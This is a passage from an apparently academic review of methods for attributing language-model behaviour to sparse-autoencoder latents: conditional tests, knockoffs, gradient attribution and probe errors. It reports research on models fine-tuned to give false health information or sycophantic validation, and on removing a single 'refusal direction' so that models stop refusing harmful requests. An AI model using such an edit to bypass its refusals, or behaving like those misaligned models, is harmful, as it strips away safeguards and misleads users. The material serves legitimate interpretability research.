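Testing is easy if the other features take only a few values. If the "harmful request" feature is either on or off, a researcher can take the prompts where it is on, check whether the "about to refuse" feature is related to refusals among them, and repeat this for the prompts where it is off. With continuous features, no two prompts share the same values, so the researcher has to assume something about how prompts with similar values compare.

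He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, illustrate the danger with an example. C is drawn from a normal distribution, and D is its thirtieth decimal digit. A is D plus noise of variance 1, and B is D plus separate noise of the same variance. A and B have a correlation of 0.89, and C looks unrelated to both. A and B are independent given C, because C determines D, but anyone who doesn't know to look at the thirtieth digit will conclude that they are dependent given C.

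Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a conditional independence test has a false positive rate of at most 5 percent for all continuous distributions, it detects any real dependence at most 5 percent of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random. The proof takes data in which X and Y are dependent given Z and hides a copy of X in the distant digits of Z. X is now independent of Y given Z, because Z reveals X, but the test can't distinguish the altered data from the original. Since the test rarely rejects on the altered data, it rarely rejects on the original data either.

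Many practical tests guarantee only that the false positive rate approaches 5 percent for each distribution as the sample grows. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that even these tests can't reliably detect every dependence, although some do better than chance against every alternative. Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming that the other features are discrete, that the relationship changes smoothly with them, or that the distribution of X_j given the others is known.

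Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on two regressions. One predicts X_j from the other features, and the other predicts Y from them. For prompt i, let R_i be the product of the two residuals. With n prompts, the test statistic is

T = √n · (mean of R_i) / (standard deviation of R_i)

If X_j is null and the regressions are accurate enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level. The test can miss a dependence if the positive and negative residual products cancel on average.

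He and colleagues find that false positives in practice come mainly from errors in such regressions, rather than from hidden digits. For example, suppose the refusal score is X1 plus independent noise of variance 1, so that X2 is null. The correct regressions predict X2 as 0.9·X1 and the score as X1. If both slopes are estimated 0.1 too low, each residual contains 0.1·X1, and the product of the residuals averages 0.01 instead of 0. With 10,000 prompts, T averages about 2.2 and the test wrongly rejects about 60 percent of the time. This error rate rises with more prompts unless the regressions also improve.

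### How knockoffs work

Candès and colleagues use decoys called knockoffs. They assume that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features but nothing about how the behavior depends on them. This assumption has some appeal for language models because a researcher can record activations on millions of prompts without generating or labeling any responses.

1. Create a decoy for each feature without looking at the behavior. Swapping any set of features with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all features and decoys unchanged.
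2. Fit one model, such as a lasso, to the features and decoys together.
3. For each feature, compute W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|, where b_j is its coefficient and b̃_j is its decoy's.
4. Select the features whose W_j reaches a threshold.

In the two-feature example, one standard construction gives the decoy of X1 a correlation of 0.9 with X2, the same as X1 has, and 0.8 with X1 itself. A null feature and its decoy are statistically interchangeable, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. A relevant feature should usually score higher than its decoy, making W_j positive.

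This symmetry gives the researcher a way to estimate false discoveries. For any threshold t, about as many null features have W_j ≥ t as have W_j ≤ −t. The number of features at or below −t is therefore a cautious estimate of the number of null features among those selected. With a target rate q, the threshold is

τ = the smallest t for which (1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

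The extra 1 makes the guarantee hold in finite samples. For example, 12 features might have W values of 3.0, 2.6, 2.3, 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −0.4 and −1.0, with a target of 20 percent. The table shows some of the possible thresholds.

| Threshold t | Features at or above t | Features at or below −t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
| 1.2 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 14% |
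| 1.0 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 29% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 22% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 20% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 30% |

The smallest threshold that meets the target is 0.7, so the rule selects ten features. With a target of 10 percent, it would select none, because the numerator is at least 1 and the ratio can't fall to 0.1 with fewer than ten selected features.

The guarantee applies to the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of null features among those selected. This rate is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so any single list may contain a larger share of null features.

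Strong correlations reduce the method's power, that is, its chance of detecting relevant features. In the two-feature example, the decoys X̃1 and X̃2 satisfy X1 + X̃1 = X2 + X̃2. If the refusal score were X1 − X2, it would also equal X̃2 − X̃1, and no analysis of the data could show whether the features or the decoys produced it. *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (2020) attributes the loss of power to the fact that a feature can be rebuilt from other features and decoys. Candès and colleagues note that when there are many features, this construction tends to make each decoy almost a copy of its original.

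### Enkhbayar's 129 latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. The SAE has 32,768 latents at the layer studied, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. The data were 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, each labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. At a target false discovery rate of 10 percent, the method selected 129 latents, with a threshold of 0.158. The threshold rule implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

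Enkhbayar calls this the first application of knockoffs to mechanistic interpretability. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues had already used knockoffs to select learned concepts in image classifiers (*Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, 2023). Testing SAE latents with an explicit error rate is still useful, since researchers often choose latents by inspection or by an arbitrary cutoff.

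Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 percent of the 512 latents "genuinely encode task-relevant information" and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The experiment doesn't support this division, partly because the decoys don't match the latents closely enough. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a normal distribution with the latents' estimated means and covariances, so they are almost never exactly zero, but one of the selected latents was exactly zero on 95 percent of inputs. Swapping that latent with its decoy would visibly change the data, so the signs of null latents need not behave like coin flips.

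Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the error in each feature's estimated distribution given the others. They also note that matching only means and covariances can fail when the features have heavy tails. Their bounds describe the worst case, so the true rate in Enkhbayar's experiment could still be close to 10 percent. One way to check would be to keep the real latents, generate labels from a known few of them, and count how many others the method selects.

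The outcome in this test is the label that people gave each sentence. A selected latent helps predict that label, but Pythia may never use the latent to generate text. Even a network with random weights would probably yield some sentiment latents, because its activations still reflect which words are in the sentence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking for this by repeating the analysis on randomized versions of the network and comparing the results.

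A latent that fails the test may still be relevant. The method may select neither latent in a near-duplicate pair, because each adds little information beyond the other. It may also miss relevant latents because it lacks power, especially since Enkhbayar used the construction that tends to produce decoys nearly identical to the original latents. The latents with the most negative W values, which Enkhbayar calls "actively misleading", may be null latents that scored lower than their decoys by chance. The threshold rule relies on such cases to estimate the number of false discoveries.

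Enkhbayar also reports that the average W of selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rejected ones. Because the method selects latents with a high W, splitting pure noise at a threshold would also produce a gap of this kind. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the limitations section that statistical association doesn't imply causal importance.

### Testing by betting

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) tests the model's own output instead of a human label. Teneggi and Sulam study image classifiers that convert an image into an internal vector H and use it to compute a score Ŷ for each class. A concept such as "stripes" has a direction c_j, and its strength in an image is the dot product Z_j of c_j and H. One hypothesis they test is that the score is independent of a concept's strength given the strengths of all the other concepts, written Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Z_−j.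 They also test whether, for a single image, knowing a concept's strength changes the distribution of the score when the strengths of some other concepts are already known.

The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of K_0 = 1. In round t, the bettor stakes a fraction v_t and receives a payoff κ_t between −1 and 1, so that

K_t = K_(t−1) · (1 + v_t·κ_t)

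Each round compares a real image's values with an altered set in which the concept's strength has been redrawn from its distribution given the other concepts. A scoring function, learned from earlier rounds to tell real sets from altered ones, scores both, and the payoff is positive when the real set scores higher. Under the null hypothesis the two sets are interchangeable, so the payoff averages zero and the probability of wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. At the 5 percent level, the test therefore rejects when wealth reaches 20. A bettor who staked half the wealth and received a payoff of 0.4 every round would grow it by 20 percent a round and reach 20 in 17 rounds.

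This test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough without inflating the error rate, unlike an ordinary test. Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly they reach rejection, but they have not yet proved that this order is correct. When testing several concepts, they require stronger evidence for each to control the false discovery rate. To reject s of 20 concepts at the 5 percent level, each needs a wealth of at least 400/s.

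One experiment applied the method to a network trained to count colored digits in synthetic images. The number of blue zeros affected the number of green fives, which in turn affected the number of red threes. Blue zeros and red threes were therefore correlated, but the number of blue zeros gave no further information about the number of red threes once the other counts were known. One version of the conditional test controlled its false positive rate and detected real dependencies. A version that could detect only linear differences almost never rejected the null hypothesis, so its failure to reject gave no information about the concepts. With only 100 images, even the better version ranked an irrelevant digit above a relevant one.

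The method would be hard to apply to SAE latents because it has to redraw each concept's strength given the strengths of all the others. Teneggi and Sulam do this by giving more weight to images whose other concepts have similar strengths. This is practical for about 20 concepts, but with thousands of latents it would have the same problem as shuffling within bins.

### Directions at right angles

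The test is still needed when the score is a simple dot product of H with a readout direction w. Teneggi and Sulam prove that, when H has at least three dimensions, a concept can be related to the score even if its direction is at right angles to w, and can be unrelated to the score even if its direction is not.

Suppose H is drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and w and c_j point along two different axes, at right angles to each other. The squares of H's coordinates sum to 1, so if the concept's strength is 0.9, the score must lie between −0.44 and 0.44. The score and the strength are therefore dependent, even though the directions are at right angles.

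For the converse, they construct vectors in which the score and the concept are independent although w and c_j are not at right angles. Two dimensions are enough if H need not have length 1. With c_j = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8), and two independent random numbers A and U, H can be (A, (U − 0.6·A)/0.8). The concept's strength is then A, and the score is U because the second coordinate cancels the effect of A.

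Case A gives a simpler example of the first kind if X1 and X2 lie along perpendicular axes. The readout direction is then the X1 axis, so editing X2 alone doesn't change the score. Yet X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with the score, because the correlation on natural prompts also depends on how the features vary together. The angle between X2 and the readout direction therefore isn't enough to determine how well X2 predicts the score on those prompts.

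### Dependence graphs over latents

Conditional tests can also help distinguish direct links between latents in a cluster from indirect ones, which counts of joint activation can't do. A conditional dependence graph joins two latents with an edge only if they remain related when all the others are known. Suppose three normally distributed features form a chain in which each depends only on the one before it, and neighbors have a correlation of 0.9. The first and third have a correlation of 0.81 but no edge between them, because the second accounts for all of that correlation.

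Nodewise lasso estimates a graph of conditional dependence between latents by regressing each latent on the others. The lasso sets most coefficients to zero, and the researcher draws an edge between two latents when each has a nonzero coefficient in the other's regression. This method estimates conditional dependence when the data are normal, but sparse latents are not normally distributed, so for them it captures only the linear part.

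A preliminary experiment applied this method to an SAE with about 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma-2-27B. The researcher first kept the most correlated candidates for each latent, then repeated the regressions on 30 random samples of text. Each repetition had a control in which the researcher shuffled every latent separately. About 205,000 edges appeared in at least one repetition, but the controls produced almost as many (196,000). Requiring an edge to appear at least twice left 57,000 edges, compared with about 2,000 in the controls. Only 302 edges appeared in all 30 repetitions.

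Some of the small groups formed by those 302 edges made linguistic sense, such as one for possessive pronouns. Many of the smallest groups contained near-duplicates with similar directions, but across all the stable edges, edge strength was only weakly related to how similar the directions were. The initial screening by correlation could have removed latents that are related only when the values of other latents are known. Stability across samples of the same text doesn't show that the latents are meaningful units.

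Such a graph contains no information about the model's output. Its main use for attribution would be in choosing which latents to test as a group. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests inferring the interactions among a model's components from ablations as well as recorded activations. It also calls for new multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons.

### What a test could add to a claim about refusal

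Suppose a researcher claims that a model's "about to refuse" latent is more than a stand-in for its "harmful request" latent. A test of this claim should use the model's own behavior as the outcome Y, such as whether a sampled response is a refusal. The latents should be measured at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Otherwise a latent might predict refusal only because it detects an apology that the model has already started writing.

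Rejecting the null hypothesis would show that "about to refuse" carries information about refusals that no other latent on the list carries. This would rule out the situation of X2 in case A, provided the list includes the latent that "about to refuse" might be a proxy for. "About to refuse" could still be a proxy for something not on the list, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The test needs prompts on which only one of the two latents fires. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, "harmful request" fires on 500, and "about to refuse" fails to fire on only 25 of those. Suppose the model refuses 90 percent of harmful prompts when both latents fire and 80 percent when only "harmful request" fires. The standard error of a rate based on 25 prompts is 8 percentage points, so the test would often miss a difference of 10 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the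 researcher would need about 130 of these rare prompts, or more than 5,000 prompts from the original mix.

Looking for the rare prompts directly would be more efficient. Choosing prompts by their latent activations doesn't change the hypothesis, which concerns the probability of refusal given those activations. But any decoys then have to match the distribution in the chosen sample. The prompts should also be independent of each other, so 130 rewordings of one request would not work.

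To test hundreds of latents with knockoffs, the researcher would also need a large set of unlabeled activations and a model of the activations' distribution that reproduces their exact zeros. The researcher would have to group near-duplicate latents and test one hypothesis per group. Even then, controlling the rate of false selections does not test the effect of an intervention, as Guo and colleagues point out about Enkhbayar's method.

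## Why association does not give the effect of an intervention

Conditional tests do not measure how a model responds when a researcher steers or deletes a latent. Guo and colleagues prove that recorded activations and outputs generally do not determine this response. They also explain why predictions based on such records go wrong and how the model's gradients supply the missing information.

### The first-order effect of an edit

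Let H be the activations at one layer, at every token of a prompt except the first, and let F(H) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An edit changes H to H + Δ(H). Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so Δ is constant. Deleting a latent subtracts its contribution, which is large on some prompts and zero on others, so Δ depends on H.

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of H. Guo and colleagues multiply it by the edit and average over prompts:

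α(Δ) = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ]

They call α the intervention attribution. It is a first-order estimate, meaning the effect the edit would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate throughout the edit. If the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of a latent and the edit lowers the latent by 3, the predicted change is −0.6.

In case A, the refusal score is X1 alone, so α is 1 for raising X1 by one unit and 0 for raising X2 by one unit, whatever their correlation. In case B, the score is X1 + X2, so α is 1 for both. Because the toy model is linear, these values equal the actual effects of raising each feature by one unit.

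In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used gradients to approximate activation patching, which needs a separate run of the model for every activation it tests. The approximation needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients, to estimate the effect of patching every activation. Nanda estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times for patching each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, and recommended the method for generating hypotheses to test with real patches. Marks and colleagues later applied the same estimate to SAE latents.

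### What natural prompts leave open

If X1 and X2 are equal on every natural prompt, the recorded scores show how the model behaves only when X1 = X2. Models that return X1, X2 and 5·X1 − 4·X2 would all fit this data equally well, but raising X1 alone by one unit would change their outputs by 1, 0 and 5 respectively. Collecting more prompts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these models, and neither would a better statistic, because correlations, probe weights, conditional Shapley values and knockoff scores all come from the same data.

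The formal statement generalizes this example. Let V be the set of directions that can be built by adding and scaling differences between natural activations. Choose any vector ζ at right angles to V and any natural activation x₁, and define a second response function:

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

For every natural activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two functions agree. But the gradient of F_ζ is ∇F + ζ everywhere, so the attribution under F_ζ is α + ū·ζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū does not lie in V, ζ can be chosen to make this sum any real number. The recorded data are then compatible with every value of the first-order effect. The effect of the full edit also shifts by ū·ζ. The proof assumes only that adding a linear term to an admissible response function gives another admissible one.

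In the example with exact copies, V is the diagonal, and ζ can be t·(1, −1) for any number t. Adding the extra term to a model that returns X1 gives X1 + t·(X1 − X2), so raising X1 alone by one unit changes the output by 1 + t.

The theorem doesn't cover our usual example, where the correlation is 0.9. Independent noise separates the two features, so differences in their values point in every direction and V is the whole plane. With unlimited data we could learn the response everywhere, but in practice this is hard because few prompts separate the features by much.

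Real experiments can be much closer to the case of exact copies. Guo and colleagues mostly compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, and each such group in their evaluation data had at most 11 prompts. The differences among 11 activations span at most 10 dimensions, while a single token's activation in the smallest model has 768. In all four models they studied, more than 99.9 percent of the typical steering edit's length lay outside the span of the observed differences. This figure is for small groups of prompts, and a larger sample would span more directions.

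A researcher with the model's weights can compute its response in any direction, so the ambiguity affects only conclusions drawn from recorded data. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats steering as a similar identification problem and examines whether control directions are uniquely determined.

### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

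A probe can turn an association into a prediction about an edit. Regressing the output on a latent's score (the dot product of the activation and the latent's direction) gives a slope β. The probe predicts that an edit raising the score by one unit will change the output by β. Guo and colleagues call the prediction for a given edit ρ and split the difference between ρ and α into three parts.

Let γ be the average gradient, and let v be the way all the activations move on natural prompts when the probe's score changes by as much as the edit changes it on average. Then

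ρ − α = (ρ − v·γ) + (v − ū)·γ − E[ (Δ(H) − ū) · (∇F(H) − γ) ]

The first part of the error comes from curvature. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is its cube. The output rises by 2 when the activation goes from −1 to 1, so the fitted slope is 1. The gradient of x³ is 3x², which equals 3 at both points, so the probe underestimates the effect of a small edit by 2 per unit. This error is zero if the output is linear in the activations, or if the activations are jointly normal and no coordinate is fully determined by the others.

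The second part is omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a regression leaves out a relevant predictor. In Guo and colleagues' example, two coordinates are always equal on natural prompts, the output is the second coordinate, and the probe reads only the first. The slope is 1, so the probe predicts that raising the first coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0. Because the coordinates rise together on natural prompts, v is (1, 1), whereas the edit is (1, 0). The gradient is (0, 1), so the second part of the formula is (1, 1)·(0, 1) − (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 1, which is the whole error.

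At a correlation of 0.9, the same bias is slightly smaller. A probe that reads only X2 predicts an effect of 0.9 in case A, where the true effect is 0, and 1.9 in case B, where the true effect is 1. Giving the probe both features corrects these predictions. This fails when the features are exact copies, and with thousands of latents, a probe would need a lot of data to separate highly correlated ones.

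The third part arises when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. Suppose an activation x is 0 or 2 equally often, the output is x²/4, and the edit deletes the activation. On half of the prompts, the edit and the gradient are both 0. On the rest, the edit is −2 and the gradient is 1. The product of edit and gradient is therefore 0 on half of the prompts and −2 on the rest, so its average, α, is −1. Multiplying the probe's slope of 0.5 by the average edit of −1 gives a prediction of only −0.5. Steering avoids this error because it applies the same edit to every prompt.

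The last example also shows a weakness of α. Deleting the activation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The probe predicts this change exactly, while the gradient overstates it by a factor of two. Guo and colleagues' formula describes how a probe's prediction differs from the first-order effect, but experiments are needed to determine whether the first-order effect is close to the actual one.

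### Predictions compared with real edits

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving a word's last letter, completing a sentence about John and Mary, and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected latents using 7,063 prompts and measured effects using 1,755 others.

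One experiment steered the ten latents with the largest probe slopes for each task, each by a quarter of a standard deviation of its score. The gradient's prediction was closer to the real effect than the probe's for all 380 combinations of latent and task. The typical probe slope was 130 to 400 times as large as the real effect, depending on the model. The gradient was almost certain to be accurate at this scale, because the typical edit changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 percent. The size of the probe's error is more informative, and sampling noise does not explain it. In 20,000 simulations where the slopes differed from the effects only by noise, the median gap was never as large as the observed one.

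Deleting a latent is a harder test because the edit is larger. The next table covers deletions of single latents that changed the output. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

| Model | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign | Average error of gradient | Average error of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
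| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe does worse than a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as a wrong sign. Their probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for any latent that fires only on earlier tokens. Fitting probes to scores averaged over all the tokens nearly eliminated this problem, but the averaged probes still typically overstated the first-order effect by a factor of 3 to 18, and their sign disagreed with it in 16 to 54 percent of cases.

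The gradient also predicted both results in the earlier "Turkish" example. For the top-ranked latent, the predicted standardized change was 0.012 and the actual change was 0.015. For the 23rd-ranked latent, the predicted change was 0.224 and the actual change was 0.201. Deleting the top-ranked latent moved the activations four times as far as deleting the 23rd, but in a direction that hardly affected the answer.

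Adding up such predictions for a group of latents can fail. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the summed predictions for deleting two sets of ten latents were increases of 0.18 and 0.32 in the log-probability of "Italian". Deleting the sets actually lowered it by 0.14 and 0.07. On the same prompt, the predictions for the two latents from the Turkish example were close to the real changes when each latent was deleted alone. Deleting a set is a much larger edit than deleting one latent, and a sum of separate gradients also leaves out interactions between latents.

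Large steering steps also make the size of an effect harder to predict. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a latent's highest recorded activation, the gradient still had the right sign in at least 93 percent of cases for every model. At five times that amount, the actual effect per unit of steering differed from the prediction by more than half the prediction's size for 65 to 74 percent of latents selected by disentangled importance and 39 to 60 percent of those selected by probe slope. The gradient was still usually closer than the probe, but neither reliably predicted the size of the effect.

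### Choosing which latents to edit

A score that is useless for predicting the size of an effect can still rank the latent with the largest effect first. Guo and colleagues tested this in 28 combinations of model and task, using the latent with the largest response to steering. With steps of one standard deviation, the gradient ranked that latent first in all 28 combinations, disentangled importance in 4, and the probe slope in 2. Random choice would have picked it in about 3. When they steered at five times the maximum activation, the gradient ranked it first in only 5.

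They also selected sets of up to ten latents and deleted them on prompts not used to compute the gradients. The sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations tested. This comparison favors the gradient by design, since each gradient-chosen set was the one with the largest estimated effect when deleted.

Disentangled importance allocates credit after separating correlated features into independent coordinates. The gradient sets had larger effects than its sets in 23 of 28 combinations and led by 0.49 standard deviations on average, but they trailed by 0.21 on Gemma-2-2B. The 95 percent interval that allows for the choice of tasks runs from −0.18 to 1.44, so the experiment doesn't establish which rule is better. This outcome is compatible with the non-identification theorem, which implies that a score computed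 from natural prompts can't guarantee an effect, though such a score may still lead to useful latents.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the latents a probe relies on with those that affect the answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe that detects truth. They ranked the latents by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting 16 latents that ranked high in both changed 13 percent of answers, and deleting 54 changed 27 percent. Deleting latents that ranked high only for their match to the probe changed 6 percent, and deleting random latents changed 1 percent.

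The contrast was weaker on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and deleted them on the other half, deleting the shared latents changed 12.2 percent of answers and deleting the probe-only latents changed 8.5 percent. The probe ranking also ignored how strongly each latent fires. Deleting latents chosen with activations taken into account changed 17.6 percent of answers, compared with 6.1 percent for the 16 latents best aligned with the probe. Much of the failure came from judging latents by direction alone, and using recorded activations helped correct it.

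Steering results also suggest that association does not give the effect of an intervention. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), latents whose effect on the generated text matched the words they promote were much better for steering than latents that only fired on those words. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set to steer with, and that latents similar in direction to a probe steered about equally well. A latent can steer well but matter little when deleted, because steering can activate it on prompts where it would otherwise be inactive.

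### OpenAI's attribution of misaligned answers

OpenAI's earlier method required comparing activations between two closely related models, one misbehaving and one normal. The latents whose activations differed most didn't necessarily affect the behavior. The method that Dupre la Tour and Mossing published in December 2025 computes its scores from one model.

1. Find prompts to which the model sometimes gives a bad answer and sometimes a good one, and sample one of each.
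2. For each latent, estimate how much less likely the bad answer would become if the latent's reading on the prompt were set to its average.
3. Make the same estimate for the good answer and subtract it.
4. Average over the prompt's tokens and over all the pairs, then keep the 100 latents with the highest scores.

Let a be the activation on a token, ā its average over many prompts, d the latent's direction, and g the gradient of the answer's loss (its negative log-probability). The estimate in step 2 is

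δ = −(g·d) · ((a − ā)·d)

Suppose a latent's activation is 3 above average, and each further unit would lower the bad answer's loss by 0.2 and the good answer's loss by 0.05. Then δ is 0.6 for the bad answer and 0.15 for the good one, and the latent's score is the difference, 0.45. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt's tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. Comparing those activations would therefore show no difference between the two answers.

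Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish choosing latents by attribution from choosing them by gradient alone, which finds directions that could produce an answer even if they were inactive when the model gave it. For example, in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the output is 2·h2 + h3 and h2 is always zero. The gradient for h2 is 2, twice that for h3, so h2 looks like the better target for steering. But the attribution for h2 is zero because h2 never differs from its average.

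The score uses the projection of the whole activation onto the latent's direction d instead of the latent's own activation, so an inactive latent can receive credit if its direction is similar to an active latent's.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained to give false health information, and to 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not. They then steered with each selected latent and had GPT-5 grade the resulting answers. The method ranked the same latent first in both studies, and steering with that latent had the strongest effect. Amplifying it in a normal model increased misaligned answers by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent.

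This latent was named "provocative" because it promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable" and fires on heated political argument. Steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary text. The experiment shows that adding the latent can cause both behaviors in a normal model, but not how much of the original bad behavior depended on it, since strong steering can produce extreme text through a mechanism that the misbehaving models did not use.

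### Where gradients mislead

A gradient can be nearly zero for a feature that has a large effect. In the earlier model, the log odds of refusal are −3 when both features are off, and each feature adds 6. When both are on, the probability of refusal is 99.99 percent and the curve is almost flat. The gradient estimate of the drop in probability is 0.07 percentage points for removing one feature and 0.15 for removing both, but the actual drops are 4.7 and 95 points. If the researcher measures log odds instead, the gradient gives the exact effects, 6 for each feature and 12 for the pair. The choice of output measure can therefore determine whether the method detects an important feature.

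One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the original value and its replacement. Marks and colleagues used ten points and found that this corrected underestimates in the earliest parts of a small model. In the refusal example, it would recover the 4.7-point drop from removing one feature. That drop is small because the other feature is enough to cause refusal, so even a perfect estimate of each feature's individual effect can miss redundancy.

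In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify another way to miss an important component. A component may raise the output directly but lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent gives −0.99 and an estimated total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To correct for this, they block the gradient through one later layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

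Kramár and colleagues advise checking the highest-ranked components with real patches. This removes false positives but can't recover components whose gradient-based rank was too low for them to be checked. To estimate how much was missed, they also patch random subsets of the remaining components.

Some of these errors are predictable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, the standard approximation of a function near a point. If an edit changes an activation by δ, and H now stands for the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

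∇F·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

In the example where the output is x²/4, the first-order estimate of the effect of deleting an activation of 2 is −2. Adding the second-order term, which is 1, gives the true effect of −1. Zhang and Wang use the size of the second term relative to the first as a warning score, which is 0.5 here. A score near zero suggests the gradient is reliable, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

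Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the response of later layers, so the shape of the patched neuron's own activation function predicted the error poorly. A version of the correction that divides the edit into five steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The correction treats each component separately, so edits to several components at once also require terms for every pair. The summed predictions on the Italian prompt omitted these interactions.

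A gradient can also accurately predict the effect of small edits but not large ones. In the earlier switching model, which returns X1 unless the two features differ by 1.5 or more, the gradient for X2 is zero on more than 999 in 1,000 natural prompts. This correctly reflects how little the model uses X2 in normal operation. But a researcher who steered X2 far enough would trigger the switch, and could not have predicted this from the gradient.

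Guo and colleagues limit their claim to the first-order effect of a specified edit. They leave aside whether a latent is necessary for a behavior, sufficient for it or its only cause. In case B, the gradient gives the exact effect of "harmful request", which is 1. But "about to refuse" has the same effect, so it would be false to claim that the model refused only because of "harmful request".

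## Refusal: one feature, several, or a chain

Refusal is the best-known behavior attributed to a single internal feature. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. They called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

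This claim is about the effect of editing the direction, and what the direction represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or might have no simple meaning. In one of their examples, Gemma 7B with the direction added declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The edit may have triggered a refusal that the model then justified, or it may have made the model treat the request as dangerous and therefore refuse.

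### What a difference of means contains

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

They computed r at every layer and at each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. This selection ensures that the direction affects refusal, but not that it represents only one property.

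Every property that differs on average between the two groups contributes to r, in proportion to the difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, "harmful request" fires on 500. "About to refuse" fires on 475 of those (95 percent) and on 25 of the other 500 (5 percent). Suppose each feature equals 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and their directions d1 and d2 have length 1 and are at right angles. Then

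r = 1·d1 + 0.9·d2

This direction has a cosine of 0.74 with "harmful request" and 0.67 with "about to refuse", so it represents both almost equally. Grouping the prompts by whether "about to refuse" fires barely helps separate them, because the resulting direction, 0.9·d1 + d2, has a cosine of 0.99 with r. Adding r raises both features, so the refusal score would increase whether the model used the first feature, the second or both.

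A researcher can use the 50 mismatched prompts to separate the two. For instance, within the harmful prompts, they can subtract the average over the 25 on which "about to refuse" is inactive from the average over the 475 on which it is active. "Harmful request" is constant in this comparison, so the difference is d2 alone.

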